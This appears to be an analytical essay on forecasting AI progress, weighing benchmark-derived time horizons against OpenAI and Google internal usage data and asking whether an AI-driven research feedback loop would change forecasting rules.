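Naam argued in November 2026 that benchmark trends are badly misleading about what AI can do and how fast it is improving. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish data on how their own staff use AI. Naam compared the length of internal tasks that models complete 80% of the time with the length that their benchmark scores imply. For the same models, the length implied by benchmarks was 33 times the internal length at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

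When Naam instead used the best models available on 1 September, the benchmark method gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons on internal work of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's figure seems compatible with the headline of the Russian-language article mentioned earlier, which says the company's agents complete 46% of short research tasks on their own.

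The internal figures are a useful warning, but the 26.7 hours needs as much scrutiny as they do. Naam reconstructed it by converting scores on the Epoch index into task lengths, and METR didn't measure it. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 27 minutes in November 2025, so reaching 26.7 hours by September would have taken a doubling every 48 days, nearly twice as fast as METR's steepest trendline. Extending that trendline to September gives about 4 hours, and extending the one for models since 2023 gives about 2. Those estimates are 10 to 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is still a large gap but much smaller than 133-fold.

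In an addendum, Naam responds to the criticisms that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two, and that some of the tasks may be impossible.

The last of these could explain a surprising amount. Real work includes requests that no agent could complete, for instance because it lacks access to a file or because the person asking hasn't decided what they want. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, a model must then do better than 80% on the possible ones, which means shorter tasks. With a success curve as shallow as the one METR fitted to Opus 4.5, the effect grows quickly:

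| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 15% | 11 |
| 18% | 51 |
| 20% | no task is short enough |

If about one task in seven were impossible, that alone could account for most of a 10-fold gap. METR removes or repairs broken tasks, so this affects its own horizons much less. The 50% horizon would also be far less sensitive to broken tasks and would make a fairer comparison.

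Impossible tasks don't explain slow growth as easily, because a constant share of them would shrink every horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. Naam's more important claim is therefore that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict.

Four months is a short record, though. At METR's pace since 2023, a horizon should grow 1.9-fold in that time. If the June estimate were 25% too high and the October one 25% too low, the measured growth would be only about 15%. Staff may also give agents harder and vaguer work as the models improve, which would hold the measured horizon down even if the models were getting better at any fixed set of tasks. A company could check this by running its old models on its new tasks.

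Whether Anthropic is far ahead is harder to judge, because Naam had little Anthropic data. He criticises the company for this and says OpenAI has set the standard for openness. On released models, Anthropic isn't far ahead, and the redactions conceal how far ahead it is internally. But METR and Naam could easily both be right. One company may be improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks while messy research work at two others improves slowly.

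### Does a feedback loop change the rules?

Most of the rules for a slow year carry over. A single fast year should raise the forecast by the ground already gained and raise the expected pace by less. Call Anthropic's old pace 1 unit a year, and accept the estimate of 1.9 for the past year. The table shows how far ahead of the old trendline the company would be after two more years:

| What the forecaster assumes | Lead over the old trendline, in years of old progress |
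|---|---|
| One-off jump, old pace returns | 0.9 |
| Nothing about the cause | 1.6 |
| AI's share of the speed-up (80%) lasts | 2.3 |
| The whole speed-up lasts | 2.7 |
| The pace multiplies by 1.9 again each year | 9.4 |

The second row uses the random-walk rule from the slow-year example, with 19 months at the old pace and 12 at the new one. If we know that AI assistance caused most of the speed-up, we have reason to use the third row instead. Hiring sprees end and good ideas get used up, but a company that has a useful AI research assistant this year will normally still have it next year.

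The feedback loop in the last row needs a different kind of evidence. In such a loop, better models speed up research, which produces better models sooner, so the pace keeps rising. The full version, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help, is called recursive self-improvement. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Such an extrapolation assumes the loop will keep getting stronger. A doubling of the pace isn't enough to establish that, because a one-time benefit from better tools would look the same so far.

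A loop also means that a forecast could underestimate progress by much more than it could overestimate it. Over two years, a plateau can remove at most two years of progress, while the case in the last row of the table adds more than nine. That is a good reason to prepare for a loop even at a fairly low probability, but it doesn't make a loop more likely.

The earlier formula for research speed suggests watching the share of research that AI can speed up. If that share is only half, research as a whole can't become more than twice as fast. A second 1.9-fold increase would bring the pace to 3.6 times the original, which would require AI to speed up at least 72% of the work. A third would bring it to 6.9 times and require at least 85%. This calculation leaves out training compute, which progress also depends on, but including a second input that AI can't speed up would make these increases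 harder to achieve.

Bot Mutiny reports that, according to the assessment, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training models. Researchers described "signs of life" and thought such contributions could come soon. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously in 2027, but people are still needed to complete the loop in which AI improves AI.

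METR also didn't find a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident in that conclusion, because its understanding changed several times during the work. Even if the conclusion is correct, growth in compute could still slow around 2028, as many forecasters expect. A loop could speed up research until then and run short of chips afterwards.

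Forecasters have moved their dates earlier in response to a fast pace even when they thought it was temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, the forum post that predicted an early return to slower growth, still took the current rate to suggest a median timeline of three years to AGI. Expecting both a slowdown and a short timeline is reasonable, even without a feedback loop, if progress during the fast years brings AGI within reach.

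A claimed feedback loop, like a claimed limit on compute, needs evidence separate from model scores. That evidence should show what share of research steps AI completes without help, and whether each new generation of models raises the pace again while compute grows at the same rate. METR saw some evidence of this kind, but most of it is redacted. McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis of how fast it is progressing. If that analysis includes the share of research that still needs a person, outsiders will be able to judge the last row of the table.
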